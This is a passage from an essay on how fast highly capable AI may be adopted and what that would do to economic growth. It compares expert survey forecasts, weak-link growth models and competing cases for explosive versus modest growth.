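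Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts for tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a specific worker, such as a surgeon, may make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to.

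A simpler change in wording also had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the years in which the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that beat people at every task, the 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight.

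The gap between the forecast dates for tasks and jobs has also changed too much from survey to survey to be a measure of how long diffusion takes. It was 104 years in the 2022 survey and 69 a year later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a newer round, which the research group AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Its dates were 2042 for tasks and 2098 for jobs, a gap of 56 years. Researchers had hardly learned enough about the spread of technology in that time to cut their estimate nearly in half. The gap also depends on the probability used. In the 2023 survey, the dates with a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for tasks and 2037 for jobs.

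Even the newer survey answers are two years old. About 10% of the invited researchers responded, and the researchers who ran the survey think it underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues used to find participants. The 2023 respondents expected it to take 22 years before AI could prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but by 2026 AI had constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations.

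A small survey from October 2026 suggests that opinion has changed a lot. Of 103 AI researchers, 22% thought AGI already existed and another 44% expected it within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey's definition of AGI was easier to meet, since a system only had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. None of these surveys covered how long employers would take to use such a system.

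### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of 339 experts about AI adoption, among other topics (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel answers a new set of questions every month and includes highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. For many questions, panelists give low, middle and high estimates, and they explain their reasoning in writing.

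| Median expert forecast, 2025 | Level at the time | 2030 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% | – |
| Adults who use AI for companionship at least daily | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | – | 20% | – |
| US electricity used by AI | 1% | 7% | 12% |

The median expert gave a one-in-four chance that the share of work hours would be below 9% in 2030, while the median member of the public expected a share of 10%.

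When the institute asked panelists to forecast work hours, it showed them a starting level of 2% from an early version of the study it relied on. A later version implied about 4%. A panelist who expected use to grow ninefold would have said 37% with the newer figure, but one who thought 18% sounded plausible might have given the same answer.

*Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?* gives a panel forecast in which the share of US work hours assisted by AI rises from 4% in 2025 to 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. Harvard's tracker put the share at 5.7% in August 2025, above the panel's figure for that year, but at 5.3% a year later. It would have to rise by about half from there to reach 8% in 2027.

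We can estimate a diffusion time by fitting a logistic curve to the panel's figures for 2025 and 2030. If AI eventually assists with half of all work hours, it takes about 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of that ceiling, reaching 90% around 2037. If it eventually assists with all work hours, it takes about 13 years and reaches 90% around 2041. The panel didn't forecast either ceiling, and an hour counts as assisted even if the person does most of the work. Still, both curves imply that AI will spread through work hours more than twice as fast as electric drive spread through American factories.

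The panel has also made one of the few expert forecasts of when a very capable system will be on sale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

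The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall probability reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters expected it slightly sooner, with a median of 2047 if it happens.

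These dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's, even though its Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) has to match the top experts, not just the 90th percentile. The cost limit and the requirement that the system be on sale explain some of the difference, but surely not most of it. The panel also answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

There is good reason to think the panel underestimates how fast AI capabilities will improve. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and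 the public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

The panel's members underestimated what the models could do this year, but their adoption forecasts may not be too slow as well, because the share of work hours spent with AI stayed roughly flat. A forecaster who corrects for the underestimate should expect a superhuman system sooner, but has no similar reason to expect employers to take fewer years to adopt it.

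The experts give a 35% chance that AI will be about as important as electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance that it will be even more important, at least on the scale of agriculture.

### Weak links

Even if a superhuman system goes on sale and employers use it for everything it does well, output might rise slowly because of what economists call weak links. These are tasks that remain slow or costly and limit total output, however fast the other tasks become. The economist Charles Jones has developed this idea with several co-authors, including Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

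If a product requires ten one-hour tasks and one worker does them in turn, the worker finishes one product every ten hours. If AI makes five of the tasks instantaneous, the worker needs five hours and output doubles. If it makes nine instantaneous, the worker needs one hour and output is ten times as high. In general, making a share s of the work instantaneous multiplies output by 1/(1 − s).

If AI did half the work instantly, output would only double, because the other half would take as long as before. Automating 90% of the work this way would raise output tenfold, and automating 99% would raise it a hundredfold. An economy could therefore automate for years with modest results, then speed up sharply as the last slow tasks were automated.

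The calculation also assumes the worker can move to the remaining tasks. If ten specialists do one task each and none can do another's job, automating five tasks leaves five people idle and output unchanged. Retraining can therefore delay the gains even after the AI works perfectly.

The limit gets weaker if people can do without the slow tasks. A company that can't hire enough salespeople might sell through its website, and a patient might take a better drug instead of waiting for an operation. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how readily people replace one thing with another as their relative prices change. Zero means no replacement at all, as in the example. With the kind of production function that Chen and many other economists use, and with workers free to move, output is multiplied by

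(1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

for any σ below 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Half of tasks instantaneous | 90% of tasks instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every task is essential) | 2 times the output | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.8 | 32 times | 100,000 times |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

The bottom rows are absurd as forecasts, since no task becomes instantaneous and everything needs some materials and energy. They show how much the results depend on the elasticity, which nobody can measure well for technologies that don't exist yet. If workers can't move, an elasticity of 0.5 gives multiples of 2 and 10, the same as the first row.

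Jones and Christopher Tonetti, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a weak-link model to American economic history and used it to project future growth. Growth accelerates in their model, but very slowly. Output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The acceleration adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth up to 2040.

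This is a useful warning against assuming that brilliant software would make everyone rich at once. But the model's speed of automation is based on past machines, which each took over a small set of tasks and needed people to design the next machine. A TED-AI could take over most desk tasks within a few years of each other. If it did, that historical speed would no longer apply, though the idea of weak links still would.

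### The case for explosive growth

Some people in the AI industry expect very fast economic growth. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several examples before arguing against them. Dario Amodei has said AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* says growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. One doubling a year would be 100% annual growth.

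The reasoning behind such numbers is ordinary economics. If a country keeps adding machines but not workers, each new machine adds less output than the last, because there are fewer workers per machine. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, this limit would go away, and twice as many machines would produce twice as much, including twice as many new machines.

How fast a fully automated economy grows depends on how much its machines cost relative to what they produce. Suppose a quarter of output goes into building more machines, and 5% of them wear out each year. If the machines are worth three years of output, which is very roughly the ratio for buildings and equipment in rich countries today, new ones add 8.3% to the stock each year and the economy grows by 3.3%. If they are worth only one year of output, it grows by 20%. Even complete automation would therefore give fairly normal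 growth unless robots and chips produced much more per dollar than today's capital, or people invested far more of their income.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), add that a growing AI workforce would produce new ideas that make all the other machines more productive. They examine nine objections, including regulation and bottlenecks in production, and think most are unlikely to be decisive. They conclude that explosive growth is plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

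Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, lets people test this argument with their own assumptions. In the model, investors buy chips to train or run AI. More computing for training and better algorithms raise the share of tasks that AI can do. The chips that run AI determine how many digital workers can do those tasks. These workers raise output, and investors spend some of it on more chips. If a user assumes that full automation requires an achievable amount of training, output soon grows by more than 10% a year.

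GATE allows for weak links and makes a very sudden rise in investment expensive, but its assumptions about adoption are much more optimistic. In its basic version, AI starts work on a task as soon as it can do the task and there are chips to run it, with no delay for legal review or the next annual budget. GATE is therefore a good guide to how fast computing power and money would allow the economy to grow, but a poor guide to how much slow adoption by ordinary employers would limit that growth.

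### Moll and Imas's case for 4–5%

The economists Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. Yet they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline.

One suggestion is to ask first how much richer we will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large grows by 16.6% a year, and at that rate it would be a hundred times as large after 30 years. Many people who would readily predict growth of 15% a year would hesitate to predict a tenfold rise in income by 2041.

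The baseline also implies a sharper acceleration than it first appears to. American growth is now about 2% a year, and it won't rise immediately. If growth stayed at 2% for the next five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the following ten for the economy to double by 2041.

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory permits an explosion, and say they could produce one with a slightly extended version of a model they teach undergraduates. Their objection is that several things must all be true at once:

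- Firms across the whole economy automate quickly.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, and not on personal services, scarce physical goods or anything else that still needs human work.
- Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

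The condition about spending is the weak-links argument applied to consumer spending. If haircuts and nursing still need people while software becomes nearly free, people will spend only a small share of their money on software, and improving it further will add little to GDP.

Chen's stress test is a reason to take the condition about buyers seriously. A firm that replaces employees with AI saves money, but its former employees buy less from other firms. Those firms then make less profit and have more reason to replace their own staff. The best-paid fifth of Americans account for an estimated 47–65% of consumer spending, and many of them do the kind of desk work that AI would take over first. Very fast adoption could therefore reduce growth for a time, unless governments or new kinds of work replaced the lost income.

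I don't think all five conditions are strictly necessary, though.

 

If machines can do nearly all the work and pay for themselves within a year, output can grow by 20% a year with no change in technology, as in the example above. Automated research would make explosive growth faster, but cheap enough machines could cause it on their own. Explosive growth depends much more on rapid automation across the economy than on automated research.

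Moll and Imas consider annual growth in American GDP per person above 10% extremely unlikely. They have bet money on a weaker claim, that growth will stay below 15% in every year through 2033, so they could still win if it reached 12% in 2032.

### Which assumption makes the difference?

Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers the years to 2030. It runs one model with different inputs, which makes it easier to see what drives the results. Jones is Charles Jones, who also made the weak-links argument.

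| Scenario | Result by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Modest | AI adds less than half a point to GDP growth and a tenth of a point to unemployment |
| Substantial | GDP rises by 8%, and employment in cognitive work falls by 4% |
| Extreme | GDP grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed |

If the 8% in the substantial scenario comes on top of normal growth, the economy grows about 4% a year, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The extreme scenario matches the top of Amodei's range. In that scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, so it assumes very fast adoption as well as very capable AI.

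Generative AI is now used during 5.3% of American work hours and saves 2.1% of them, so its present share of the work is probably near those figures. For that share to reach 48% by the end of 2030 on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, it would have to grow at a rate that takes it from 10% to 90% in five to seven years. Electric drive took about 31 years to make the same climb, and the share of American businesses that use AI at all is on course to take seven to nine, on the curves with the higher ceilings. AI's share of cognitive work would therefore have to grow at least as fast as the share of businesses using it is growing now.

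The table below shows how different speeds would affect growth under the simple weak-links formula, assuming every task is essential and workers are free to move. The table leaves out all other sources of growth.

| Share of all work made instantaneous | Over 5 years | Over 15 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% a year | 4.7% a year | 2.3% a year |
| 90% | 58% | 17% | 8% |
| 99% | 151% | 36% | 17% |

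Automating half the work produces explosive growth if it takes five years, but an unremarkable boost if it takes 30. Easier substitution also matters, but less over this range. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating half the work over 15 years produces annual growth of 9.7% instead of 4.7%. Most of the disagreement about growth therefore comes from different views of how much of the economy's work AI will take over within a decade or so. That depends partly on the available robots and computing power and partly on employers.

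*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, the study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters. The economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress by 2030, meaning AI that could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive.

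According to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*, most groups expected the economy to grow no faster than 4% a year even if that happened. Only the AI industry specialists expected faster growth. The economists did expect the share of American adults who have or want a job to fall from about 62% to 59.3% by 2030 in the rapid scenario. Their growth forecasts look low for a system of that ability, but if it went on sale in 2029, employers would have had only about a year to use it by 2030.

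Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders expect too much because they generalise from their own surroundings. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this from a survey of Anthropic's staff and American adults. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The relative gap was far larger for their own work. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present job by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers.

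Both groups may be right about their own jobs. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of other Americans say that tasks suited to AI take them a quarter of the usual time or less. Anthropic's staff, like OpenAI's researchers, work where AI is most useful, so their experience is better evidence about what the next models will do than about how quickly a hospital or a building firm will use them.

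### Why saturation and growth can come years apart

A technology can saturate its market without much effect on GDP. Every programmer in the world could use a superhuman coding system for everything, but programming is only a small part of the economy. If it accounts for 2% of all costs, then by the simple weak-links formula, making it instantaneous would raise output once, by about 2%. Larger gains would come only after other industries used the cheap software to change what they do.

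The boost to growth also tends to peak before adoption is complete. Suppose AI makes its users 30% more productive and takes ten years to spread from 10% to 90% of potential users. At the midpoint, when new users are joining fastest, it adds almost 3 percentage points a year to growth. At 90% it adds about 1 point, and at 99% about a tenth of a point. The economy stays richer, but AI can keep adding to growth only if it improves or people find more uses for it.

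Offices might all have a TED-AI by 2035 while factories are still waiting for robots, so the fastest growth could come long after the software market is saturated. Firms may also need years to reorganise before AI raises their output, as they did with electric motors and computers.

Growth can also come before adoption. A new data centre counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not anyone ends up needing it. Investment in AI is already large enough to affect the American economy, although most firms use AI lightly. A construction boom could therefore lift growth before most customers had adopted a superhuman system, and growth could fall back when construction stopped, just as they were starting to use it.

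Moll and Imas point out that GDP may also miss some of the benefit. A family that gets excellent medical advice free from an AI, instead of paying a doctor, is better off but has bought less. If enough families did this, the use of superhuman AI could become nearly universal while GDP growth hardly changed.
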